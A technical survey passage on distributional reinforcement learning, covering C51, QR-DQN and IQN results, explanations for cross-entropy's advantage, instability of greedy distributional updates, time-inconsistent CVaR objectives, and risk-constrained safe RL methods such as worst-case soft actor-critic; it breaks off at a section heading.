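Agents can't use a table of states in problems with images or sensor readings, so they use neural networks to produce the numbers the table would hold. The standard test in this research was a set of 57 Atari games. C51 uses the network and most of the training procedure of DQN, an earlier agent that predicts one expected return for each action. C51's grid of returns runs from −10 to 10. Like DQN, C51 computes its targets with an older copy of the network, so the targets change less often.

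Bellemare and colleagues used five games to choose the number of grid points and tested the agent on the other 52. More points always gave better results on the five games, and the 51-point version beat DQN on all of them. It trained at about 75% of DQN's speed. The learned distributions were surprisingly wide for games that are nearly deterministic, and many looked like bell curves. They attribute this to the repeated projection onto the grid.

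Dabney and colleagues replaced the fixed grid with 200 quantiles in QR-DQN, using a quantile loss that they smoothed near zero. Their implicit quantile network, IQN, takes the quantile level as an input, so it can estimate the return at any level, and trains on randomly chosen levels. The 2018 paper that introduced IQN compared the agents using scores on which 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester:

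| Agent | Output for each action | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | expected return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 51 probabilities | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 200 quantiles | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | quantile at any level | 1,019% | 218% |

A few games with enormous scores dominate the mean, so the median is a better measure of overall performance. All four agents choose actions by expected return, and the three distributional agents clearly outperformed DQN. But they also used a different loss and a newer optimiser, so learning distributions may not account for all of the improvement. The results also come from only a few training runs per game.

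### Distributional critics in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents still use distributional critics, but often make little use of the distributional Bellman equation. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model that learns from its own attempts at tasks. Its critic takes camera images and a language command and predicts probabilities for 201 ranges of return. It learns these by minimizing cross-entropy against the total reward collected in each recorded attempt. The targets contain no estimate for a next state, so training the critic involves no Bellman updates. The robot's training uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, to judge whether an action did better than expected.

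Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration*, use Bellman targets without a grid or fixed quantile levels. Their critic starts with a random number from a normal distribution and moves it step by step until it becomes a sample of the return. To train it, they draw a sample y of reward plus γ times the next return, and teach the network the direction from the starting number to y. The agent improves its policy using the average of several samples, and uses their spread to control exploration. The paper reports scores 31.6% above a rival flow-based agent and 112.3% above the older agent SAC in a humanoid running task. But it also introduces a new kind of policy, so these gains do not show how much the critic contributed.

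### Does the distribution help if the agent uses only the mean?

In the categorical example above, the update moved the mean from 1 to 1.05. The ordinary TD update gives the same result, 1 + 0.1 × (1 + ½ − 1) = 1.05. The results match because mixing two distributions mixes their means in the same proportions, and the projection preserves the mean as long as no return falls outside the grid.

Lyle, Bellemare and Castro proved in 2019 that this makes the two kinds of agent equivalent when they store their estimates in a table. If both start with the same means and see the same transitions, their means stay equal, so they choose the same actions. Nothing else the distributional agent learns affects its behaviour. The equivalence also holds for estimates that are linear in fixed features, if the distributional agent learns the cdf by minimising the squared Cramér distance. With neural networks,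 the researchers found that the two agents performed differently, but the distributional agent did not always do better.

The theorem does not cover C51's update, even in the tabular case. C51 stores a score for each grid point and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In the coin-toss example, a cross-entropy gradient step of 0.1 on these scores moves the mean from 1 to 1.01, not 1.05. The theorem rules out the explanation that C51 succeeds because knowing the distribution automatically gives better estimates of the mean, but the loss and the network remain possible explanations.

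The theorem also doesn't cover quantiles, because the quantile projection changes the mean. Rowland and colleagues found that this can be an advantage. They estimated expected returns in nine small processes that combined deterministic or random transitions with deterministic, normal or exponential rewards. After 1,000 updates with the best constant step size for each method, quantile TD with 128 quantiles had a smaller squared error than ordinary TD when the rewards were exponential or when only the transitions were random. Ordinary TD was far better when everything was deterministic, because it could take full steps with no noise to average out. Quantile TD was less sensitive to overly large step sizes.

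The explanation is that quantile learning reduces noise but can add bias. One surprising reward can move a quantile only slightly, so the average of the quantiles is a steadier estimate of the expected return than a running mean, but it can settle at the wrong value. Suppose a one-step problem gives a reward of 10,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 and nothing otherwise. The expected return is 1, but the highest of 128 quantile levels is about 0.996, so all the quantiles and their average are 0. These experiments are good evidence that quantile learning can help without a neural network, but they do not show how much of QR-DQN's advantage on Atari, where the games are close to deterministic, has the same cause.

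### The case for the loss function

Another explanation is that networks learn more easily when they classify than when they fit a number. Imani and White tested this in 2018 on ordinary regression problems, with no agent and no returns. They replaced each target number with a narrow bell curve over a grid and trained the network by cross-entropy. Predictions improved, and their tests suggested that most of the gain came from easier optimisation, since the target distributions were artificial and contained no extra information.

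Farebrother and colleagues applied the same method to reinforcement learning in 2024. Their critic computes the ordinary target, r + γ times the expected return of the next state, and blurs that single number over the grid. In the coin-toss process, the targets are therefore 0.5 and 1.5, and the learned distribution has a variance of ¼ plus the variance of the blur, while the true variance is 1/3. This critic does not estimate the return distribution, so it would be unsuitable for measuring tail risk. On Atari, it still scored higher than both squared error and C51. They also reported gains from cross-entropy with larger networks and in robot manipulation and chess. I know of no better evidence in this debate, because the experiment uses C51's loss without learning the return distribution.

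The 2017 C51 paper included an early hint of this. One of its variants stored only the mean, as a single probability between two endpoints, and was trained by cross-entropy. It beat DQN on three of the five development games.

Bounded gradients are a plausible reason for cross-entropy's advantage. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction equals the prediction error, which can be arbitrarily large. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each raw score is p_k − q_k, which always lies between −1 and 1. Curvature may also matter, because gradient descent is slow when a loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. *XQC* (2025), which presents an agent for continuous control, shows that this imbalance is bounded for cross-entropy but not for squared error, under assumptions about the network and with a penalty on large weights. In practice the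 agent performed well without the penalty, and its loss did not always have the shape that the analysis assumes, so the theorem is at best a partial explanation.

Cross-entropy may also better reflect how much errors in value estimates harm the policy. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove that the mean absolute error of value estimates gives better control than the mean squared error over how far a policy falls short of the best one. They also show that cross-entropy is more closely aligned with the absolute error. In their experiments with linear estimates, algorithms that used cross-entropy could outperform those that used squared error. These experiments involved no deep networks, so easier optimisation of such networks cannot fully explain cross-entropy's advantage.

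### Guarantees that improve when costs or variances are small

In papers from 2023 and 2024, Wang and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for learning the distribution itself. They measure regret, the total cost an agent incurs over N episodes beyond what the best policy would have incurred. When the cost of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, standard regret bounds grow like √N. Wang and colleagues fit cost distributions by maximum likelihood and obtain a "small-loss" bound that grows like √(c*·N), where c* is the expected cost of the best policy. For N = 10,000 and c* = 0.01, this reduces the main term from 100 to 10, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

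Their later "second-order" bound replaces c* with the variance of the costs under the policies the agent tries. The new bound is at least as good, because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean. It is much better when costs are high but predictable, and its main term disappears if every policy has a fixed cost.

The choice of loss matters because cross-entropy can penalize two errors of the same size differently. Estimating a probability of 0.01 as 0.1 gives the same squared error as estimating 0.5 as 0.59, but adds about four times as much to the expected cross-entropy. The larger penalty is appropriate because an outcome with a probability near 0 has little variance, so the data can determine its probability more precisely.

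These bounds require strong assumptions. The set of distributions that the agent can represent must contain the result of every Bellman update of its members, and the environment must have a simple enough structure. To explore, the agent must also find the most optimistic of all the distributions compatible with its data, which is not feasible with a large network. The small-loss bound also does not require learning a distribution. In 2024, Ayoub, Wang and others proved a similar result for learning from a fixed dataset, using an algorithm that predicts only expected costs and replaces squared error with a logarithmic loss. The second-order bound is therefore the stronger argument for distributional learning, but nobody has shown that it explains the Atari scores.

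### A recent test in chaotic systems

In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) look for an advantage for distributional reinforcement learning in systems where tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. They assume that moving the current state a distance d changes the distribution of the next state by at most K·d in 1-Wasserstein distance, with γK < 1. If rewards also change by at most L·d, the return distributions from two states a distance d apart differ by at most Ld/(1 − γK).

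This theorem does not distinguish the two kinds of learning because, as the paper acknowledges, expected returns satisfy the same bound. The means of two distributions never differ by more than the 1-Wasserstein distance between them. The assumption γK < 1 can also fail in a deterministic chaotic system that the agent observes fully, because the next-state distributions of two nearby states are then single points that separate as fast as the trajectories do.

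The evidence for a distributional advantage therefore comes from the experiments, in which QR-DQN had smoother loss surfaces and less variable targets than DQN, and higher final returns in some control tasks. Those experiments compare a quantile loss with a loss on expected values, so they don't show whether the distribution or the bounded gradients caused the improvements. Testing a critic that uses bounded gradients but predicts only the mean, like the one Farebrother and colleagues tested on Atari, would help separate the two effects.

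## Choosing actions: unstable greedy updates and objectives beyond the mean

The convergence results for repeated updates assume a fixed policy, but an agent that is improving its policy changes it as its estimates change. C51 and QR-DQN choose the action with the highest estimated mean when they act and when they compute the target for a next state. The means then converge as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the distributions may not. If an agent optimises something other than the mean, such as the CVaR of its costs, the best action in a state can also depend on what happened before.

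### Updates that pick the highest mean

The greedy distributional operator updates a guess in the same way as the operator for a fixed policy, except that in each possible next state it uses the action whose guessed return distribution has the highest mean.

Taking expectations gives the ordinary Bellman equation for optimal values, so each update multiplies the largest error in the means by at most γ. The distributions can behave very differently, as Bellemare and colleagues show with a small example. The first state leads to a second state with no reward. In the second state, the agent can end the run with a reward of 0 or take a gamble that ends it with a reward of 1.1 or −0.9, each equally likely. The gamble has a mean of 0.1, so it is the better action.

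Suppose the guess is correct everywhere except for the gamble's payoffs, which are guessed to be 0.9 or −1.1. Each is 0.2 too low, so the 1-Wasserstein distance from the truth is 0.2. But the guessed mean is −0.1, so the operator picks the reward of 0. Without discounting, the update gives the first state a return of exactly 0, when the true return is 1.1 or −0.9. The distance rises from 0.2 to (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1 (or to γ with discounting). If the gamble's true mean is 0.01 and the guessed mean is −0.01, the distance rises from 0.02 to 1. The operator is therefore not a contraction, and Bellemare and colleagues argue that no other distance between distributions would make it one.

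The error in this example is temporary. The same update corrects the guess for the gamble, and the next one gives the first state the right distribution. Errors like this are also temporary whenever there are finitely many states and only one optimal policy. Once the errors in the means are less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions in every state, the greedy policy is optimal and stays optimal. From then on, each update applies the operator for that fixed policy, which is a contraction. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 10 and a gap of 0.1, the greedy policy is guaranteed to be optimal only after about 530 updates.

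### Ties between actions

If two actions have the same mean, the operator needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose the gamble pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both actions have mean 0. Bellemare and colleagues consider a rule that picks the gamble if the current guess for the first state is a certain return of 0, and picks the reward of 0 otherwise. The first state's distribution then alternates forever between a certain return of 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1, so this operator has no fixed point.

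Ties can also produce return distributions that no fixed policy has. In another of their examples, an agent is always in the same state with γ = ½ and chooses between a sure reward of ½ and a coin toss for 0 or 1. Every policy has an expected return of 1. The return is exactly 1 if the agent always takes the sure reward and uniform on [0, 2] if it always tosses the coin. If it takes the sure reward once and tosses the coin from then on, the return is uniform on [½, 3/2]. No policy that chooses the coin with the same probability at every step has this distribution. If the tie-breaking rule switches actions at every update, the variance of the chosen action's return eventually alternates between 1/15 and 4/15. In general, Bellemare and colleagues prove only that the distributions approach the set of return distributions an agent can get by switching between optimal policies over time.

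The operator has a unique fixed point again if it ranks all optimal policies in advance and always uses the highest-ranked one when they tie. It then applies the same policy at any optimal set of distributions, and the operator for a fixed policy has only one fixed point.

However, this condition does not guarantee that the updates reach the fixed point. Suppose states U and V give no reward and lead to each other, and the initial guess is a return of 1 from U and −1 from V. Each update flips the signs of both estimates and multiplies them by γ. In an earlier state, one action gives 0 and leads to U, while another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability and leads to V. The true means of the two actions are equal, but their estimated means never are, and the action with the higher estimate changes at every update. The tie-breaking rule therefore never applies, and the distribution passed back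 to earlier states keeps switching between almost no spread and a wide one.

Papers sometimes omit these conditions. Bloch (2026), in *Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning*, states that the greedy operator is not a contraction but has a unique fixed point, without mentioning ties. The one-state example contradicts the claim of a unique fixed point. If ties always go to the sure reward, the fixed point is a return of exactly 1. If they always go to the coin, it is the uniform distribution, and if the rule keeps switching, there is no fixed point. The claim is correct if there is only one optimal policy. *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability* (2025) states this assumption, which it takes from the 2023 textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland.

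Switching between actions with the same expected return doesn't lower an agent's average return. But it can change the learned return distribution, so a risk estimate based on that distribution may depend on when training stopped. Bellemare and colleagues also suspect that this instability can keep a neural network's policy from converging, and that C51's gradual updates help by averaging the competing distributions.

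### Which objectives can backward recursion optimise?

An agent that knows the whole return distribution can replace the mean with another score, such as a quantile or a CVaR, and choose the action that scores best. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) worked out when this gives the best policy in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The procedure starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it computes the exact return distribution of every action, keeps the action with the highest score and passes that action's distribution back to the previous step.

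For this to find the best policy in every such problem, the score must pass two tests:

- Mixing two distributions with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse their ranking. Otherwise the best action in one state could depend on what happens in states that the agent might have reached instead.
- Adding the same constant to all returns must not reverse a ranking. Otherwise the best action could depend on the rewards already collected.

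Quantiles fail the first test, and the probability of reaching a target fails the second. Suppose an agent needs a total of 10 and can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 10. Only the gamble can reach 10 if the agent has nothing so far, but the sure reward is better if it already has 9.

By a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous score that passes the first test ranks distributions by an expected utility E[f(G)] for some function f. Marthe and colleagues show that the second test leaves only linear and exponential functions. Apart from rescalings that don't affect the ranking, the only scores that are continuous in 1-Wasserstein distance and pass both tests are therefore the mean and the exponential utility

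U(G) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θG)], for θ ≠ 0.

A negative θ makes the agent averse to risk, and as θ approaches 0 the utility approaches the mean. For a normal return with mean m and variance s², it equals m + θs²/2. (The paper leaves out the factor ½.)

Exponential utility qualifies because exp(θ(r + G′)) = exp(θr) × exp(θG′). A reward r already collected multiplies the expectation for every action by the same positive number, exp(θr), so it cannot change which action is best. In the corridor that offers a sure 0.5 or a gamble for 2.5 or −1.5 at each step, an agent with θ = −1 values the gamble at about −0.825, so it takes the sure reward at every step, however much it has won or lost.

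Discounting breaks this property. The later return now appears as exp(θγG′), so the agent has to use θγ at the next step, θγ² at the one after that, and so on. Chung and Sobel's method for exponential utility makes this adjustment, but the best action then depends on the time as well as the state. Only the mean still allows the agent to use the same score at every step.

The theorem means that the older recursions could already optimise exactly any continuous objective that a recursion on whole distributions can. The theorem doesn't limit what an agent can learn about a fixed policy, whose CVaR is easy to calculate once the return distribution is known.

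### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

CVaR fails the first test, as a two-stage problem shows. In the first stage, a fault occurs with probability 0.1. If there is no fault, the total cost is 0. If there is one, the agent can choose a repair that costs 6 or a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent aims to minimise CVaR at tail fraction β = 0.1.

Judged from the start of a run, the gamble is the better plan. Under the repair plan, the worst tenth of runs are those with a fault, and they all cost 6. Under the gamble, 5% of runs cost 10 and the rest cost 0, so the worst tenth costs 5 on average.

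Once the fault has occurred, the repair has a CVaR of 6, while the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes all have a cost of 10. The agent now prefers the repair, even though its original plan already allowed for the fault. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

Both calculations are correct. Viewed from the start, the outcomes with a fault are the worst tenth that β refers to, so only the average cost after a fault matters. An agent that recalculates after the fault considers only the worst tenth of those outcomes.

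### CVaR of the whole run and CVaR at every step

One way to avoid the conflict is to define risk recursively. Stepwise CVaR, also called nested CVaR, works backwards, replacing the random future at each state with its CVaR. In the example, the repair has a stepwise CVaR of 6 and the gamble has one of 10, both at the start and after the fault. The agent therefore prefers the repair at both points.

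But stepwise CVaR measures something different from the CVaR of the total cost, and the difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1. At β = 0.1 each step has a CVaR of 1, so the stepwise value is 10. The total cost reaches 10 only if all ten steps incur a cost, which has a probability of one in ten billion. The CVaR of the total cost, which is the average over the worst tenth of runs, is only 2.85. A designer who chooses a limit for one of these measures but computes the other will get a very different policy.

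Some distributional agents choose, in each state, the action whose own return distribution has the best CVaR. In effect, they make a new plan at every step. In the example, this leads to the repair, so the total cost has a CVaR of 6 when 5 was possible. Marthe and colleagues point out that such agents are not guaranteed to find the best policy for the score they use. They add that in some experiments these agents reached higher average returns or learned faster, possibly because changing the score affects how they explore.

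The appropriate risk measure depends on the problem. If the designer is responsible for the distribution of total costs over many runs, the CVaR of the whole run is appropriate, and the agent should stick to its plan even when the plan looks reckless halfway through. If someone else has to accept the risk at a later stage, such as a patient whose treatment has already gone badly, the risk should be measured from that stage onward, even if the fault that led there was unlikely.

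### Keeping track of the remaining budget

To minimise the CVaR of the whole run, the agent needs to remember more than its current state, but Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the CVaR of the total cost X is the smallest value of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/β over all c. We can minimise over policies and c in either order, so for a fixed c the agent minimises the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds c. If we treat c as a budget, the agent needs to know only its current state and how much of the budget remains, and ordinary backward recursion works again.

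Suppose a fair coin decides whether the first stage costs 0 or 8, and the agent then faces the same choice as before, a sure cost of 6 or a gamble for 0 or 10. Let β = ½. If the agent always makes the same choice, the worst half of runs costs 14 on average, whichever choice that is. Choosing at random doesn't help as long as the probabilities ignore the first cost. The budget method does better:

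1. Start with a budget of 8.
2. If the first stage costs 0, the remaining budget is 8. The sure cost of 6 stays within it, while the gamble exceeds it by 1 on average. The agent pays 6.
3. If the first stage costs 8, nothing remains. The sure cost exceeds the budget by 6 and the gamble by 5 on average. The agent gambles.
4. The expected excess is ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, and the formula gives 8 + 2.5/½ = 13.

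Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows that 13 is the best possible value, which every budget from 6 to 8 gives. The agent acts more cautiously after a low-cost first stage because it still has a good outcome to protect. In the earlier example with the fault, the best budget is 0, so after the fault the agent minimises its average cost and gambles as planned. Tracking the budget lets the agent follow its original plan, but doesn't remove the time inconsistency.

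With discounting, a budget of b becomes (b − C)/γ after a cost of C. Dividing by γ converts the budget into the units of the next step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) restates this rule for rewards. The rule is awkward for a neural network that takes the budget as an input, because an unused budget grows at every step. With γ = 0.9, an unused budget of 1 becomes about 194 after 50 steps.

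*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the undiscounted version, where the agent subtracts each reward from a running threshold. It confirms that an agent that knows this threshold gains nothing by choosing actions randomly. But an agent that sees only the current state may need to randomise to get the best CVaR available to it.

### An error in methods that track the tail fraction

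The remaining budget can take any value, and many researchers considered the resulting problem too large to solve efficiently. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking the tail fraction, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from another formula for CVaR, in which an opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes but cannot multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/β. If the opponent changes the probability of next state j from p_j to ζ_j, the agent continues from j with tail fraction βζ_j/p_j.

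Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail however finely it divides up the tail fractions. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, where the opponent chooses the weights that make the expected cost as high as possible. To optimise the policy, the agent must commit to it before the opponent chooses. The 2015 method instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing the weights, so the cost it calculates can be lower than any real policy can achieve.

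Suppose that with probability ½ the agent faces the earlier choice between a sure cost of 6 and the gamble for 0 or 10, and otherwise incurs a cost of 4. At β = ½, the sure cost gives a CVaR of 6 and the gamble gives 7, so the best possible value is 6.

Let z be the weight the opponent puts on the state with the choice, which is also the tail fraction there. Below z = 5/6 the sure cost has the lower CVaR, and above it the gamble does. If the agent can respond to z, the opponent does best at z = 5/6, where the expected cost is 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 4 = 5.67. No policy achieves this value. The two actions also tie at this tail fraction, so the method might choose the gamble, which is worse.

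Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the faulty step, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) studies the same construction over many steps, where each transition multiplies the tail fraction by a chosen weight. The budget method is unaffected because both of its optimisations are minimisations, so their order doesn't matter.

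Tang and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a different objective. An early method was meant to maximise the expected value of the largest discounted reward, but it swapped the expectation and the maximum, so it optimised the largest expected reward instead. Later methods corrected this by adding variables to the state.

### Combining the budget with return distributions

Bäuerle and Ott's recursion stores one expected excess for each state and budget. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) instead store a whole return distribution. They track the rewards collected so far, plus a starting amount, in a variable called stock, and score the distribution of the stock plus the remaining return.

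Because the agent now knows what it has already collected, an objective no longer has to pass the second test of Marthe and colleagues. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, backward recursion can optimise any expected utility, including the probability of reaching a target. With discounting, the objective must also rank returns the same way after all of them are multiplied by γ. The expected excess over a budget meets this condition because multiplying the costs and the budget by γ also multiplies the excess by γ.

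For infinite-horizon discounted problems, Ávila Pires and colleagues add a third condition, that the score changes by at most a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance. They don't know whether exactly this condition is necessary, but they give an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose the aim is to maximise the probability that the total reward is above 0. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the other gives nothing and lets the agent choose again. At every step, waiting looks as good as taking the reward, because the agent can still take it at the next step, but a policy that always waits never gets it.

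Under all three conditions, the policy's score gets arbitrarily close to the best possible score after enough updates. The distributions may still not converge, because several can have the same best score, as with greedy updates for the mean.

To minimise CVaR, the agent also has to choose the starting budget. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest solving the problem for all budgets to within ε and then searching over a grid of budgets with spacing ε. They give an error bound of 4ε for the resulting CVaR, but solving to within ε does not guarantee this bound when β is small. Suppose one action costs nothing and another costs 20ε with probability 0.05. The second action's expected excess is at most ε worse for every budget, so a solution to within ε may choose it, even though its CVaR at β = 0.05 is 20ε worse. The error allowed in the solution therefore has to shrink in proportion to β.

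They also built an agent, DηN, which adds stock to QR-DQN, and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. Changing the starting stock gives the same trained agent a different goal. If the agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and the aim is to finish with a total of 0, a starting stock of −3 makes the goal to collect three apples. In Pong, a single agent could reach various requested scores. This is good evidence that a network can learn to use the stock, though Pong is a simple game and hitting a chosen score is a different task from avoiding rare disasters.

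An earlier method by Lim and Malik (2022) tracks the stock during a run and uses it to choose actions, but learns only one return distribution for each state and action, whatever the stock. This is easier to learn, but the future return depends on how the agent will act, which depends on the stock. If the agent will pay for the repair with one budget and gamble with another, a single distribution can't be correct for both budgets.

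Even with the full method, the agent may get little feedback. If most runs stay within the budget, their excess is 0, so the agent can't learn from them which of two actions is safer. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* reports that, because of such difficulties, practitioners often cap rewards or design a training schedule that introduces risk gradually.

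## Constraining the distribution of costs instead of its mean

A robot that only minimises the CVaR of its costs may just stand still. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually gives the agent two signals, a reward for doing its task and a cost for dangerous events. In a typical test, a robot receives rewards for driving towards a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazardous area. It should find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep costs within a budget.

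### Constrained decision processes and their training loop

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for each step and a budget d to a Markov decision process. Let C be the total cost of an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. In the standard version, the agent maximises its expected return E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Most methods turn the constraint into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and train the policy to maximise

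E[G] − λ(E[C] − d).

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training loop adjusts it:

1. Run the current policy and estimate E[C].
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ + h(E[C] − d)), where h is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the objective at the new price, and repeat.

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) points out that most methods of this kind do not guarantee safety during learning. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) notes that with neural networks, even the final policy may violate the constraint.

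### What a limit on the mean permits

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate a second problem with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which satisfies a budget of 25, but its CVaR at tail fraction 0.1 is 100, four times the budget. The training loop makes this worse because the mean is 15 below the budget, so λ falls and the agent has less reason to avoid the high-cost episodes.

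If costs are never negative, a limit on the mean also puts some limit on the tail. The worst share β of episodes contributes β × CVaR_β(C) to the mean, so CVaR_β(C) is at most d/β. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a version of this bound that allows for errors in the learned distribution. For d = 25 and β = 0.1, the bound is 250, and a policy reaches it if it costs 250 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest.

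A mean constraint also permits small violations in almost every episode. In an example from *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), an episode has two steps. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward or cost. The budget is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, but exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes. An agent whose mean cost equalled the budget would exceed it in at least 95% of episodes.

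### Mean, chance, CVaR and almost-sure constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget, a CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and an almost-sure constraint requires the cost of an episode to stay within the budget with probability 1. The table applies these constraints to three policies with a budget of 25. Policy A is the one above. Policy B costs 10 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 160 in the other. Policy C costs 0 in 80 episodes out of 100 and 30 in the other 20.

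| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | met (10) | met (11.5) | met (6) |
| At most 10% of episodes over 25 | met (10%) | met (1%) | violated (20%) |
| CVaR at β = 0.1 at most 25 | violated (100) | met (25) | violated (30) |
| Every episode at most 25 | violated | violated | violated |

Policy A satisfies the chance constraint and policy C violates it, although C's worst episodes cost much less. A would still satisfy it if its high-cost episodes each cost a million. A CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint with the same β, because if a tenth of episodes exceeded the budget, their average cost would too. It also implies the mean constraint, since the worst episodes cost at least as much as the average one. But it can permit an episode with a very high cost if the rest of the worst episodes have low costs, as policy B shows.

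An almost-sure constraint is the strictest, and no policy can satisfy it if large costs sometimes occur whatever the agent does. Tetteh and Fleming describe a 2022 method, Sauté RL, that aims to satisfy it by adding the remaining fraction of the budget to the state. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step. Once it is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward. This trains the agent to avoid exceeding the budget, but a finite penalty can't guarantee that the agent never will.

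Zhang and Weng propose one framework for several definitions of safety, including limits on expected performance, CVaR, variance and the probability of reaching bad states. Each depends only on the distribution of outcomes, so an agent that learns this distribution can estimate any of them.

### How a cost critic changes the choice of action

A distributional cost critic learns the distribution of the cost return, the discounted sum of future costs, from each state and action. Estimating CVaR directly from simulations would require many complete episodes from every state of interest. The critic can instead learn from single transitions, including those from earlier policies, because the cost return satisfies the distributional Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) already computed CVaR from a distribution learned this way, and gave the networks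 the tail fraction as an input so that the user could change it after training.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which estimating the tail of the cost distribution matters. A short path has a higher reward and a lower average cost than a long one, but a guard occasionally makes its cost very high. The long path has a fixed cost within the budget.

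Suppose the short path has a return of 12 and the same costs as policy A, while the long path has a return of 8 and always costs 20. An agent that penalises mean cost with weight λ compares 12 − 10λ with 8 − 20λ, so it prefers the short path for every λ ≥ 0. If it penalises CVaR at β = 0.1 instead, it compares 12 − 100λ with 8 − 20λ and takes the long path once λ exceeds 0.05. Because 20 is below the budget of 25, λ then falls, and the agent may switch back. The best policy that satisfies the constraint takes the short path in one episode out of 16, which gives a CVaR of exactly 25.

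### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and others, the critics, to predict returns. It learns from a store of past transitions and gives the actor a bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices. Worst-case soft actor-critic, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a cost critic that represents the cost return from each state and action as a normal distribution with mean Q and variance V. Training repeats these steps:

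1. **Critic update.** Take a stored transition with cost c and next state s′, let the actor choose a′, and write Q′ and V′ for the critic's predictions there. The target for the mean is c + γQ′. The target for the variance is (c + γQ′)² − Q² + γ²V′, which is Sobel's variance recursion for a single transition. The loss adds the squared errors in the mean and in the standard deviation, which together are the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions.
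2. **Tail average.** The CVaR of the normal distribution is Γ = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β, where φ and Φ are the density and cdf of the standard normal distribution.
3. **Actor penalty.** Adjust the actor to increase the predicted return minus λΓ, plus the bonus for randomness.
4. **Multiplier update.** Average Γ − d over states from the store and actions from the current policy. Raise λ if the average is positive and lower it otherwise.

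With β = 1, the factor multiplying √V is 0, so Γ is the mean and the method reduces to SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean cost.

For β = 0.1 the factor is 1.755. Policy A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives 10 + 1.755 × 30, or about 63, although the true CVaR is 100. The formula can also overestimate the CVaR. At β = 0.5 it gives 34, but the average cost over the worst half of episodes is only 20.

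With an estimate of 63, the agent would still find that policy A is over budget. But if the expensive tenth of episodes cost 39 each, the formula would give about 24 and the agent would accept the policy. For a given mean and standard deviation, the normal formula underestimates CVaR the most on distributions like this one. No distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has a CVaR above m + s√((1 − β)/β), which is m + 3s for β = 0.1, and policy A reaches this limit. A cautious designer could therefore replace 1.755 with 3, but the agent would then reject many safe policies.

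These calculations assume that the critic has learned the correct standard deviation, but minimizing the loss can give the wrong one. Suppose an action costs nothing now and leads, with probability 0.1, to a state that is certain to cost 100. Without discounting, the variance target is 9,900 in a tenth of samples and −100 in the rest, which averages to the correct variance of 900. But the loss compares standard deviations. If we replace the negative targets by 0, the loss is smallest at a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 30, and the estimated CVaR falls from 63 to 27. This is another case where sampling biases a Wasserstein loss. Fitting the variance by squared error would avoid this bias.

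### A quantile critic, step by step

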